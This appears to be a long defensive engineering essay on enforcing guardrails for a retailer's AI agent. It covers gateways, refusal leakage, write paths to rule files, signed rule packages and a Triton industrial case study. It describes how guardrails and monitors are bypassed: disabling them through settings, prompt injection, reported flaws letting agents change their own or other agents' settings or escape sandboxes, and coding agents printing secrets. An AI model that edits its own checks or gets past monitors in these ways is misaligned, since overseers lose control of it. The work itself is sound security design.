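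Some products let developers configure where the guardrail runs. tdspora's *Safety Guardrails*, the manual for a tool called rulesgen, describes a single environment setting that selects local text patterns, a local classifier, a separate web service or no guardrail at all. This is convenient for developers, but anyone else who gains control of the application's environment can use the same setting to turn the guardrail off.

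An outside service hides its rules from the retailer as well as from the attacker. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) warns that clients can't tell whether an outside gateway follows its documented policies, and that some gateways may drop part of a conversation without notice. In early 2026 a customer posting as jaehyung1.lee on Microsoft's support forum reported that a content filter had begun rating previously blocked material as lower risk. The customer asked for a history of changes and couldn't tell whether the filter had improved or deteriorated, and the retailer would face the same uncertainty.

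An application can send text to an outside service for classification and still decide for itself whether to block it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that works this way, returning numerical scores for severity and confidence. The threshold stays in the customer's application, where a careless developer can ignore it. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a later option, clearly better for the retailer, in which the customer writes the threshold into a gateway policy and the gateway blocks the request.

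### Closing the direct routes

A gateway is optional if the application can reach the model without it. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes a security check for this gap on Amazon Bedrock, where callers can skip the guardrail unless an access rule requires it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced such a rule, which rejects any model call that doesn't include the specified guardrail.

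Even central enforcement has exceptions that an administrator has to find. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains how to impose one guardrail on every account in a company. The administrator must create it separately in each region. Callers can also tag parts of a prompt for checking, which may exempt the rest, unless the administrator sets the guardrail to ignore the tags. AWS recommends this setting, although its own sample policy honours the tags. AWS also says that if the policy contains the wrong identifier for the guardrail, the safeguards don't apply and the models become unavailable.

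The retailer can close the routes more simply by controlling credentials. At PayPal, applications that use the gateway's main interface hold only an internal credential. The gateway exchanges it for the model provider's credential, which the application never receives, so a leaked application file doesn't expose the provider's credential. The retailer can protect its tools in the same way. If the refund system accepts requests only from the gateway's account, neither the agent nor a rushed developer can issue a refund without passing the checks.

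The gateway also needs its own operating-system account, and preferably its own machine. Sharing the application's account can expose the gateway's keys to the application, even if the two run as separate processes. In the coding-agent experiments, one process could read another's environment variables, including secret keys, if both ran as the same user. When Li and colleagues asked for such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in four of five.

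### When the guardrail is down

A guardrail fails closed if it blocks requests when it can't reach a verdict, and fails open if it lets them through. PayPal's gateway does both, depending on which part has broken. It rejects requests if the access-control service is unavailable, and doesn't send the prompt if a required check for personal data can't finish. A broken metrics service doesn't interrupt traffic. The gateway won't start with an invalid configuration, but if a policy update fails while it is running, it keeps the last working version.

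Failing closed can be slow. Databricks allows up to 30 seconds for each guardrail call, in two attempts, before blocking the request. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure in the models that review actions for Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both products blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries, which is longer than most shoppers will wait for an answer about a product.

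An attacker has a reason to overload the guardrail whether it fails open or closed. Failing open lets harmful requests through, and failing closed shuts down the service, which was the aim of the disruptive attacker in *ConfGuard*. The retailer should fail closed for refunds, since a late refund is annoying but recoverable. For delivery questions, it could show the tracking page instead, which needs no model and so no guardrail.

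Once the gateway holds the only key to the model, a full gateway outage stops the agent, regardless of what the retailer has chosen for individual checks. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. PayPal reports 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but it runs its gateway in several regions and has the staff to support them. A retailer that can't get close to that uptime needs a plan for running customer service without the agent, which it probably needs anyway.

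### What each reply gives away

An attacker who can't access the rules can still learn about them from the replies. A reply with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information.

| Reply | Possible values | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or block | 2 | 1 bit |
| Allow, or block and name one of six guardrails | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| A score from 0 to 100 in whole numbers | 101 | 6.7 bits |
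| An explanation in a model's own words | No practical limit | No practical limit |

The six guardrails correspond to Databricks' limits of three blocking checks on requests and three on responses. When a guardrail blocks something, the error message includes its name and whether it was checking the request or the response. When a check fails, other messages identify the guardrail and the type of fault, which adds to the total.

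The information in a reply reaches its upper bound only when every possible value is equally likely. If the gateway blocks 1% of ordinary messages, the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits. An attacker can get closer to a full bit by choosing messages that the guardrail is about equally likely to allow or block. At one bit per verdict, seven verdicts are enough to identify one refund limit among 128 possibilities.

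A thousand verdicts carry at most 125 bytes of information, and a thousand scores about 830. No one could reconstruct a 750-megabyte classifier from that, but an attacker needs only a useful imitation, such as the one Yao and colleagues produced for under $85. The roughly sevenfold difference in bytes understates how much more a score helps an attacker than a verdict does. If a prompt is blocked both before and after a rewording, the attacker learns very little from the verdicts, whereas a fall in the score from 90 to 70 shows that the rewording helped.

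The retailer should therefore keep scores inside the gateway, even rounded ones.

An attacker can guess from the timing which check refused a request, even when every refusal has the same wording. Databricks checks a request before the model runs, so an immediate refusal probably came from an input check, while one that takes as long as a normal answer probably came from an output check. The retailer could hold back every refusal for a fixed time, but this would make honest shoppers wait. That seems excessive for refunds, and limiting how many messages an account can send would help more, because it reduces what an attacker can learn from every kind of reply.

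Refusals can reveal facts about the retailer's data as well as its rules. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) points out that a refusal may show that a protected record exists, that giving a reason for the refusal reveals more, and that this information accumulates over repeated refusals.

### A reason that people can appeal

A bare refusal protects the rules, but it leaves a shopper whose kettle really did arrive cracked with nothing to argue against.

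PayPal and tdspora both limit what callers see and keep the details in internal records. PayPal's gateway returns the same "not found" error whether a model doesn't exist or the developer isn't allowed to use it, and logs the real reason. When tdspora's tool blocks a request, the caller learns that a guardrail blocked it but not the category, scanner or score, which operators can look up. PayPal's version hides more, but a developer who is wrongly refused may spend an hour looking for a spelling mistake. Tdspora's version, with a way to reach a person added, would serve shoppers better.

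The retailer could reply, "We couldn't approve this refund automatically. To ask for a review, quote 58213." The number should be random, because a prefix for each category would reveal the category. The internal record should hold the message, the proposed refund, the rule that matched, the score and the version of the rules, so that support staff can find the case and overturn a mistake. Writing the record needn't delay the verdict. The guardrail model in *Protect* (2025) labels a text in a median of 65 milliseconds and finishes its explanation afterwards, for the audit log or the user.

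Some reasons are safe to give. If a shopper pastes in a card number, the gateway can give that as the reason, since the published policy already forbids it and the shopper can fix the problem. With three possible replies (allowed, card number, or sent for review), the upper bound rises only from 1 bit to 1.6, which is worth accepting to save honest people a phone call.

*Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor must tell the agent when it has refused an action, so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the action had happened. Otherwise the retailer's agent might email the shopper about a refund that nobody issued. The wording also matters. When Claude Code's monitor wrongly blocked a harmless action in the experiments by Li and colleagues, it told the agent that the agent could try another tool. For a refund, the gateway should instead tell the agent to pass the case to a human.

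### Hostile text still reaches the guardrail

An attacker who can't change a guardrail model's rules still writes the text that the model judges. Zhang and colleagues compare this with ordinary computers, where storing programs and data in the same memory is a root cause of many software flaws. The line between instructions and data is even less distinct in a language model, because any text can steer the model's reasoning.

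Databricks sends the guardrail's rules and the text under examination in separate roles, which helps the model tell them apart but doesn't guarantee that it will. Li and colleagues rate defences that train a model to favour one role over another as only partly resistant to bypass, and as neither tamperproof nor verifiable. Codex CLI's reviewer has a further weakness because it reads the agent's own justification for the action. The researchers didn't try to trick either product's monitor into approving something harmful, so their results show that hostile text can reach the monitors but not how often it would succeed.

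The best remedy is to keep free text away from decisions that don't need it. Zhang and colleagues propose a firewall that converts outside content into a fixed structure before an agent uses it. The retailer's refund rules can likewise use the order number, the amount and the order database. A shopper's story about a kettle then can't change which refunds the rules allow, though it can still persuade the agent to request a £40 refund that they do allow. Separation also doesn't stop shoppers from lying.

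Holding an action can help with cases like that. *Kairos* argues that a monitor that must allow or refuse at once will either block legitimate work or let attacks through, because it often can't tell what the user intended. The monitor it proposes can hold an action and release it later. The retailer could hold refunds until the end of the day and look for accounts with several claims, which it couldn't detect from a single message.

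*Safety Beyond the Interface* makes the more basic objection that external guardrails have access only to the model's inputs and outputs, and so have no more information than the attacker. It proposes detectors that read the model's internal state instead. A company that hosts its own model can use these, but the retailer rents one. The objection is weaker for a gateway that controls tools, since the retailer's gateway can check order records and past claims that the attacker can't see.

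### Moving the retailer from a library to a gateway

Suppose the retailer's first guardrail was a library inside the chat application, and one account held the rule files, the model provider's key and the password to the refund system. This should be easier to fix than the systems Anderson had in mind when he saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit. He was writing about operating systems with checks scattered throughout, whereas the retailer's application has outside connections only to the model and the three tools. PayPal put a proxy in front of its existing service and moved functions behind it one at a time, which let it move hundreds of applications without asking any team to change its integration.

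The retailer can follow a similar order:

1. Set up the gateway on its own machine and account, and pass model traffic through it without any checks. The library continues to do the blocking.
2. Copy the rules to the gateway and run them in a mode that only records verdicts. Compare these with the library's verdicts for a week or two and investigate every difference. Count failed checks too, because Databricks' equivalent mode lets a request through silently when a check fails.
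3. Switch on blocking at the gateway, starting with the refund rules. Send plain replies to shoppers and full records to a log that the application's account can't change.
4. Give the gateway new credentials for the model provider and the tools. Give the application an internal credential that works only at the gateway.
5. Revoke the old credentials and block the application's network connections to the provider and the tools. From the application's server, try to reach each one directly and confirm that the attempt fails.
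6. Remove the library and its rule files from the application, then switch the gateway off for ten minutes on a quiet morning to see what happens.

The retailer gets little of the security benefit before step 5. If the project stops at step 3 because everything appears to work, the retailer has added a server but left the old route open.

The added delay is modest. *Safety Beyond the Interface* gives the total time for a guarded reply as

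L = T(prompt filter) + T(model) + T(response filter) + 2 × T(network)

A refund also needs checks on the tool call and its result, which makes four checks and four network trips. The production guard model in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs a single word, allow or block, in a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds. PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request and 11 at the 99th percentile, in a benchmark that excluded content inspection and response processing. At 25 milliseconds per check and 5 per trip, the guardrail adds 120 milliseconds to a refund. Only 20 of those come from the separation, because the library would have run the same checks. A slow guard model can add far more delay than the separation does. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites latencies from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn.

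Maintenance is the larger burden. The retailer now needs at least two gateway servers, so that one can restart while the other works, and somebody has to patch them, renew their certificates, replace their credentials and respond to alerts when they stop. One day of an engineer's time each month would be an optimistic estimate. The gateway also gathers every valuable credential in one place, which Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge makes it a high-value target, and its software can have faults. The gateway is worth these drawbacks for an agent that can issue refunds, but a shop whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours should probably keep the library.

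## Controlling who can change the rules

A gateway with its own account keeps the agent away from the rules, but somebody still has to edit them, and most products offer several ways to do it. Keeping the rules secret is a weak defence, because an attacker who can change them may not need to understand them, and reading them is of fairly little use without the ability to change them.

### When secrecy helps against reprogramming

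Switching off a check takes very little knowledge. Someone can switch the retailer's refund check to record-only mode without knowing about the £50 limit or what the classifier looks for.

An attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed needs to know more. If refusals stop altogether, staff may wonder why. Raising the limit to £500 for a single customer account is much harder to spot, but the attacker must first learn that the limit exists, how the gateway identifies accounts, and which reports staff read. Secrecy can also delay an attacker who has reached a device but doesn't know how to send it a change.

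An attacker who can read the guardrail's configuration file but not edit it may learn more than the refund limit. The file may contain an administrator's password, which would let the attacker change the rules, or it may name a script that the guardrail runs from a folder the attacker can edit. The retailer should move the password out of the file and restrict who can edit the folder, because hiding the file fixes neither problem.

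In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, anyone can print the classifier's full default rules with one command. The agent can't freely edit the files that hold its own settings.

### Listing the write paths

A write path is any route by which someone can change a guardrail's rules, settings or code. Coding agents are a good case to work through because they write files as part of their job, and some of those files control what the agent may do next. Suppose the retailer's developers use Claude Code to maintain the gateway. An engineer can list the write paths as follows:

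1. Write down every value the program reads before it reaches a verdict, and every place it looks for that value, including places it tries only when another is empty.
2. Follow each pointer. If a setting names a script, a linked file or a helper program, anyone who can edit that target can change the guardrail.
3. Log in as each account, including the agent's, and try to make a harmless change. Try to create missing files as well as edit existing ones.
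4. Look for features that write settings on a user's behalf. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, that let a user without administrator rights change an allowlist through chat, although the direct route required an administrator.
5. For each path, record who can write, what checks the change and what would reveal it. Then find out whether anyone noticed the harmless changes.

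The table does this for Claude Code, mostly from the documentation that Anthropic publishes.

| Write path | Who can write | Check on the change | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings files | The developer, anyone who can commit to the project, and sometimes the agent | A format check, plus a stricter check on the agent's own edits | Project history for the shared file, an alert on file changes for the others |
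| Environment variables | Whoever controls the shell or build server that starts the program | Varies by variable | The status and diagnostic commands, for some variables |
| Command-line options | Whoever starts the session | Central settings outrank any settings passed this way | Shell history or the build script, since no settings file changes |
| Administrator's console | The organisation's Owners | A format warning that doesn't prevent saving, and the developer's consent for some risky changes | An audit log of who made the change and the old and new values |
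| Rule updates | Anthropic, through new versions | The retailer's own tests, if it has any | Release notes, or a fixed set of test actions |
| Model updates | Anthropic, or a developer who picks another classifier model | The same tests | A debug log that names the model |
| Dependencies | Publishers of packages, plugins and tool servers | Pinned versions and file fingerprints, if the retailer uses them | A fingerprint that doesn't match |

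Updates are easy to leave off the list because nobody at the retailer makes them. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked any direct push of code to a project's default branch, which holds the main copy, before version 2.1.203, and has allowed such pushes by default since version 2.1.211. A team that relied on the block would have lost it in a routine update unless it had written its own rule. The retailer should keep a short set of actions that the guardrail must refuse and test them after every update.

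Environment variables also need care, because Claude Code has no general rule for whether they override settings files. Some do, and others apply only when no file sets a value. A few variables, if set in a developer's shell, stop Claude Code from fetching the company's central policy, although Claude Code's diagnostic command shows that the fetch was skipped.

### Agents that change settings

Flaws recorded in 2025 and 2026 let several agents change settings in ways their developers hadn't intended. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes an August 2025 flaw that let hostile text make GitHub Copilot change a project's settings without the user's approval. According to Corgea's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json*, code inside Claude Code's sandbox could add settings that took effect outside it after a restart. OSV's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026)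 records that an OpenClaw agent could silently switch off the requirement for a person to approve its commands. The developers have fixed all three flaws.

An agent may also be able to edit another agent's settings. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Willison (2025) reports security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that hostile text can lead coding agents on the same machine to loosen each other's restrictions. Willison notes that well-designed agents had by then stopped editing their own settings, but this doesn't protect them if another agent can make the changes.

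Products still tend to guard mainly their own files. *Permission Profiles End-to-End* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the folders that OpenAI's Codex keeps read-only, which hold version-control data and Codex's own configuration. Claude Code's list is much longer and includes the settings of several code editors. Neither list includes the other agent's folder. If the retailer's developers use both products, an administrator should add the missing folders by hand or run each agent under a separate account.

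### Protected paths

A protected path is a file or folder to which a program applies a stricter check than its ordinary permission rules. Claude Code makes this check before it reads the developer's list of allowed actions, so adding a rule to that list can't approve edits to the settings folder in advance. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer about each such edit. In auto mode it sends the edit to the classifier, and in "don't ask" mode it refuses the edit. It allows the edit in "bypass permissions" mode, which skips nearly all checks.

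The list covers the agent's settings, shell start-up files and several kinds of file that run code automatically. It also covers the local copy of the company's central policy and the signature file stored with it.

The protection depends on people answering prompts sensibly. When Claude Code asks for permission to edit its settings folder, it can offer to allow all further edits there for the rest of the session. A developer who has already answered twenty prompts may well accept. For sensitive projects, the retailer can avoid this by starting sessions in a mode that refuses such edits outright.

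A list of protected items also has to be updated as the product changes. OpenClaw's developers had listed the settings that an agent must not change. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) records that the list omitted the sandbox policy, plugins and other settings that only the operator should control, and that the developers extended it in version 2026.4.20. They had to fix the same guard again in version 2026.4.23 because, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), the product had added settings that the list did not cover.

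This time the developers reversed the rule. An agent may now change only a few named settings, mostly for its prompt and model, and OpenClaw rejects every other change. If a developer adds a setting without thinking about security, the agent can't change it by default. This seems clearly the better design for anything that gains features regularly. If the retailer builds a tool that corrects help articles, the retailer should let it write only to one named folder instead of listing the folders to avoid.

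### Settings that lower levels can't override

Managed settings are those that an organisation deploys to all its machines and that a program ranks above anything a user chooses. Claude Code has five levels of settings and, for most settings, uses the value from the highest level that has one. Suppose people at the retailer disagree about how much the agent may do without asking when a session starts.

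| Level, highest first | Who normally controls it | Starting mode |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | The retailer's administrators | Manual |
| Settings passed on the command line | Whoever starts the session | Not set |
| Local project file | One developer, for one project | Accept edits |
| Shared project file | Everyone who can commit to the project | Plan |
| User file | One developer, for every project | Accept edits |

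The developer's user file sets every project to "accept edits" mode, in which the agent can change files in the working folder without asking. The gateway team's shared file overrides this with "plan" mode, in which the agent proposes changes before making any. The developer then overrides the shared file with a local file. The administrators' managed setting overrides all three files, so the session starts in Manual mode.

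The managed value is still only a default, so it doesn't keep the developer in Manual mode. The developer can choose another mode with a separate start-up option, which this ranking doesn't cover, or switch modes during a session. To keep developers out of "bypass permissions" mode, the administrators have to use another managed setting that disables it.

Claude Code handles lists differently, by combining them. If the administrators allow two commands and a developer allows a third, the agent can run all three without asking. The administrators can turn on a lock that makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's permission rules, including developers' stricter ones. Anthropic's *Managed settings* therefore advises administrators to move any prohibitions they rely on into the managed settings.

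In Claude Code, a rule in a project's shared file that forbids an action applies immediately, but one that allows an action applies only after the developer has agreed to trust the folder. A stranger's project therefore can't make the agent less cautious without the developer's agreement. The retailer could apply the same distinction to its own gateway by approving stricter rules quickly and looser ones more slowly.

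Administrators can disable their own policy by accident. Claude Code accepts managed settings from three sources, listed here from highest to lowest rank: a central server, device-management software and a file on the machine. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose the retailer has a 40-line policy file on every machine, and someone adds a one-line staff announcement in the console. Most of the 40 lines stop applying, with no warning. The status command lists the skipped source, and from version 2.1.242 onward administrators can combine the sources instead.

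Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls these settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because users of unmanaged devices can get around them without administrator rights. Device-management software protects the policy better because the operating system can stop users from editing it. Even then, the policy governs only Claude Code, and a developer can open another tool, so the gateway must reject rule changes from developers' accounts.

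OpenAI uses a somewhat different design for Codex. According to its *Managed configuration*, administrators can list the values that users may choose from. OpenAI's own requirements, described in *Running Codex safely*, allow two sandbox modes, one that only reads files and one that can also write within the workspace. A list is probably more convenient when several choices are safe, and it can contain a single value when only one is.

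### Rules that belong to another account

An agent's own program enforces its protected paths and managed settings, so a flaw in that program can defeat both. The operating system can still block writes to the files if they belong to an account the agent can't use.

At the retailer, a deployment account should own the gateway's rules. The gateway's account needs only read access, and limiting it to that prevents an attacker who takes over the gateway process from saving weaker rules for the next restart. Developers' accounts, and the coding agents that run under them, need no access to the live rule files.

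The folder containing a settings file needs protection as well as the file itself. On Linux, an account that can write to a folder can normally replace a file inside it, even one that it isn't allowed to edit. Settings files that don't exist yet also need protection. Claude Code's sandbox flaw arose because one settings file was unprotected if it didn't exist when the session started. The sandbox program needs protection from changes too, and Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* tells users to install it outside every folder where they allow writes.

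Restricting who owns the rules offers little protection if the agent can use a more powerful account. A coding agent usually runs as the developer who started it, so if the developer can deploy rules directly, the agent can too. The retailer should let developers propose changes and leave deployment to a separate build server.

### Approving and signing a change

With that arrangement, a rule change can follow one route. A developer or an agent proposes it in the project's repository, a second person approves it, and the build server tests and signs it. The gateway checks the signature before loading the new rules.

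The build server computes a fingerprint of the whole rules package and signs it with a private key. The gateway holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. If an attacker alters even one character of the package, the fingerprint no longer matches. The package has to contain everything that affects a verdict, including the prompts, thresholds and a fingerprint of the classifier's weights. If the signature covers the rules but not the setting that turns on blocking, an attacker can change that setting and the signature will still be valid.

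Each package also needs a version number inside the signed part, and the gateway should reject any package with a lower number than the current one. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall older rules, which still have a valid signature.

A signature shows that the build server approved a package, not that its rules are good. An attacker who controls the build server can sign anything, so the server is one of the retailer's most sensitive machines.

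Two-person approval protects against a single stolen login or a single bad decision. But if the coding agent has its own account, it can propose a change that the developer who asked for it then approves. The record shows two accounts, though only one human was involved. The retailer should therefore require approval from someone who didn't direct the agent. By default, Claude Code's classifier stops an agent from approving its own proposal or merging one that no human has approved. The repository should also enforce these limits, since the classifier can make mistakes and covers only one product.

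Vendors' consoles may not offer the same control. An Owner can save a new central policy for Claude Code, and it will reach running sessions within about an hour. Some changes, such as commands that run automatically, need the developer's consent in an interactive session, but automated runs apply them without asking anyone. A developer trying to get work done is also a poor reviewer of company policy, especially since Claude Code closes if the developer refuses the change.

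### Checks at start-up and alerts

The gateway should verify its package whenever it starts or reloads the rules. A start-up check alone would miss later edits in a program like Claude Code, which applies most changes to its settings files without a restart.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Claude Code won't start if a managed settings file isn't valid JSON. If it can't interpret the value of a lock, it usually applies the stricter setting. If it can't read the list of forbidden actions, it doesn't apply the list of allowed ones either, so that permissions never take effect without their accompanying restrictions. But it ignores an invalid limit on the program's version, because enforcing a typo could stop the whole company from using the program.

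An administrator who tries to hide a policy from developers can accidentally disable it. If the operating system blocks Claude Code from reading the managed file, for example because only the root account has access, and no other managed source supplies a policy, Claude Code records the failure but starts sessions without a policy. An administrator should test every new policy from an ordinary developer's account.

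These checks mainly catch damaged files. A correctly formatted file with the wrong rules will pass, so the gateway also needs a signature.

Alerts also have gaps. Claude Code can run a company's own script when a local settings file changes, but not when central settings arrive from the server or device-management software. The console's audit log covers changes on the server. Anthropic also documents a setting that disables all such scripts, so an attacker's change may turn off the alert meant to report it.

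The retailer should therefore have the operating system or the build server raise the alert and send it to a log that neither the agent nor the gateway can edit. The alert should give the old value, the new value and the account responsible. A small company might change its rules only a few times a week, so staff can get an alert for every change, match each one to an approved proposal and investigate any that has none.

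### Repairs in an emergency

All these controls slow down honest staff as well as attackers. Suppose people start sharing a way to get false refunds on a Saturday night, and the gateway approves one £40 claim every minute. A developer needs 10 minutes to write a new rule, 45 to find a second approver and 20 to run the tests. By then the retailer has lost £3,000. If the person on call could send all refunds to a human within 5 minutes, the loss would be £200.

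The retailer should approve in advance a few emergency actions that only make the guardrail stricter. One person could then suspend automatic refunds, block an account or disable a tool without waiting for anyone else. A disgruntled employee could still abuse these powers by stopping refunds for everyone, so each use should alert the whole team and expire after a few hours unless a second person renews it.

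If a new rule blocks every refund, restoring the previous version is usually safer than switching the check off, because two people have already approved that version. Managers will still press to switch the check off, since that is the quickest fix. The build server can re-sign the old rules under a new version number so that the gateway won't reject them as out of date, but it should refuse to restore any version that staff have withdrawn because of a security hole.

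To be able to roll back a change, the retailer should keep every signed package, together with the code and classifier that ran with it, since old rules may not work with a new classifier. Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of one of its configuration files, which helps after an accident, but five more writes could push out the last good copy. Staff should practice rollback by restoring a package on a quiet morning and timing it. Central settings for Claude Code can take longer to undo than people expect, because each machine keeps using its stored copy until it next reaches the server.

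An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting unless it has just fetched the central policy. This keeps developers from working under an old policy, but if Anthropic's server is unreachable, nobody can start the program. The retailer would probably do better to let its developers work under the stored policy for a while.

The retailer should also have a way to change the rules when the build server has failed. It can keep an emergency credential in a safe, set up an alert for whenever someone uses it, and replace it the next day. Similarly, some industrial safety controllers require a person to turn a physical key before anyone can load new instructions.

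A company with three engineers may not manage all of this. It should start with separate file ownership and an alert on every change, which take perhaps a day to set up and slow nobody down in an emergency. Two-person approval is worth the delay once the agent can spend money. Signing can wait until the rules pass through machines or suppliers that the retailer doesn't fully trust.

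## The Triton attack on industrial safety controllers

In 2017 attackers used malware that researchers call Triton, TRISIS or HatMan to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. On paper the plant had protections much like the retailer's. The controllers used an undocumented protocol, a firewall separated the office and plant networks, and nobody could load a new program unless a physical key was in the right position. The attackers got past all of these, and the plant discovered the attack only because the malware malfunctioned.

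### What a safety controller does

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps the process running by adjusting valves, pumps and burners. A safety instrumented system is like a guardrail in that it produces nothing itself. It monitors the same process for dangerous conditions and shuts the process down when it detects one, for example by cutting off the gas to a burner. It works independently of the ordinary controls, so it can still act when they fail. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by an industrial security company, engineers usually connect it to equipment that prevents the ordinary system from continuing.

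Safety engineers prefer an unnecessary shutdown to a missed danger. The controllers at the Saudi plant were Triconex models made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three main processors that run the same program, and if one produces a different result, the controller uses the result from the other two. This protects against random faults, such as a corrupted bit of memory. It should help much less against an attacker who loads the same bad program into all three.

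To change the program, an engineer writes the new version in Schneider's TriStation software on a workstation. Someone turns the controller's key from RUN to PROGRAM, the workstation sends the new version over the network using the TriStation protocol, and someone turns the key back.

### Two shutdowns

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) and an E&E News investigation identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues are more cautious in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), noting that the victim has never identified itself.

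The attackers got into the company's office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017 at the latest. Around 29 May they used an administrator's stolen login to reach the plant's engineering workstations, and they installed a back door on the one that programmed the safety controllers. On 2 June an early version of the malware made a controller trip, which stopped the refinery for a week. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted, and the attackers kept their access for another two months.

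At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August the safety system shut the plant down again. By then the malware was on six controllers, and a check comparing the program code on their redundant processors had failed. The engineers on shift saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators also examined the networks. They found unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and then the malware itself.

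The plant took ten days to recover. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks far too low. E&E News reports that the company's annual sales exceed $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so the estimate makes sense only if a very small part of the complex shut down.

The attackers probably didn't want either shutdown. US prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. An indictment isn't proof, and according to the security firm Midnight Blue, investigators apparently never recovered a final program for causing damage. But the attackers had also reached the ordinary control system, which they would have needed to create a dangerous condition that the safety system would miss.

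### Which protections failed

Some of the faults lay in Schneider's design and others in how the plant used the equipment.

| Protection | Fault in the design | Fault in use |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented protocol | Outsiders could work it out, and Schneider couldn't quickly replace it | None |
| Control over who may connect | The protocol required no login | None that mattered, since the attackers held an approved workstation |
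| Physical key | Malware already on the controller could ignore it | Staff left it at PROGRAM and dismissed the alarms |
| Separate networks | None, since Schneider told customers to isolate the controllers | Attackers could reach the safety workstation from other networks |
| Controller firmware | A flaw let a newly loaded program take full control | The plant ran an old version |

Attackers can learn how a protocol works from any machine that uses it, and under Kerckhoffs's principle designers should assume that they will. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the US government's analysis of the malware, suggests that the attackers could have worked out TriStation from network traffic, other manufacturers' manuals and a similar protocol that Schneider had documented. Schneider's own software may have been an easier source. FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh hired, found close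 similarities between the malware and a file in that software, as SecurityWeek reported. FireEye's researchers found the software components they studied on VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack*.

Secrecy did have some value. FireEye concluded that the attackers didn't fully understand the protocol code, and this may have caused the faults that exposed them. CISA's tests suggest that a simpler bug may also have contributed, because a processor faulted whenever the malware needed more than one attempt to install itself. If ignorance of the protocol caused the June shutdown, secrecy raised the risk of detection, as its defenders had argued in 1975. The plant did not benefit in June because nobody recognised the shutdown as an attack.

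Other plants with these controllers can no longer rely on the protocol being secret either. Copies of the malware are on public websites, and they contain the attackers' working implementation of the protocol.

TriStation had neither a login nor encryption. Owners could restrict connections by network address, but the attackers used a workstation that any sensible list would have allowed. Owners could also set a password. Midnight Blue notes that there was none at first, that the default was "PASSWORD", and that anyone who could observe the traffic could probably get around it. CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module* (2020) adds that enabling the password feature could expose data on the network.

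Later Triconex controllers require certificates, but CISA warns that these are only a stopgap because they are stored on the programming workstation, where an attacker could use them to sign a malicious program. The retailer would have the same problem if it kept its signing key on a developer's laptop.

The key switch on each controller came closest to stopping the attack. According to E&E News, the attackers could overwrite only the controllers whose keys staff had left at PROGRAM. Staff may have left them there to save engineers a walk to the cabinet before each change. The controllers raised alarms about the key position, but Idaho National Laboratory found that operators dismissed them because the plant's procedures only required someone to acknowledge them once a day.

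Even careful management of the key does not fully protect the controller. According to Midnight Blue, a function in the controller's program can override the read-only setting that applies when the key is at RUN. CISA found that once Triton was installed, it accepted commands whatever the key's position. Turning the key back to RUN after the infection would therefore have reassured staff without removing the attackers' access.

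Petro Rabigh had a firewall between its office and plant networks, apparently in the right place, but the attackers got through a badly configured buffer zone. Dragos explains that plants connect safety systems to other networks because shared wiring is cheaper, operators can see safety data on their usual screens, and engineers can work from their desks. A stricter design puts the safety workstation and controllers behind a firewall that only lets other systems read data. An engineer then has to go to the workstation in person to change a program, which is tolerable because safety programs rarely change.

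Security Affairs reported that Schneider considered the root cause to be the victim's failure to follow security procedures. This claim has some merit. The government advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (ICS-CERT, 2018) confirms that the malware needed unrestricted access to the safety network and the controller's key switch to be set to PROGRAM, and Schneider's manuals warned against both. But a controller without a login is secure only if every customer always follows the manual, and Schneider could have expected that some wouldn't.

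### The dispute over an unknown flaw

Early reports differed on whether Triton used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the manufacturer. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that it used no vulnerability, and Midnight Blue agreed in January 2018. Schneider then announced that Triton had used a zero-day, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices*.

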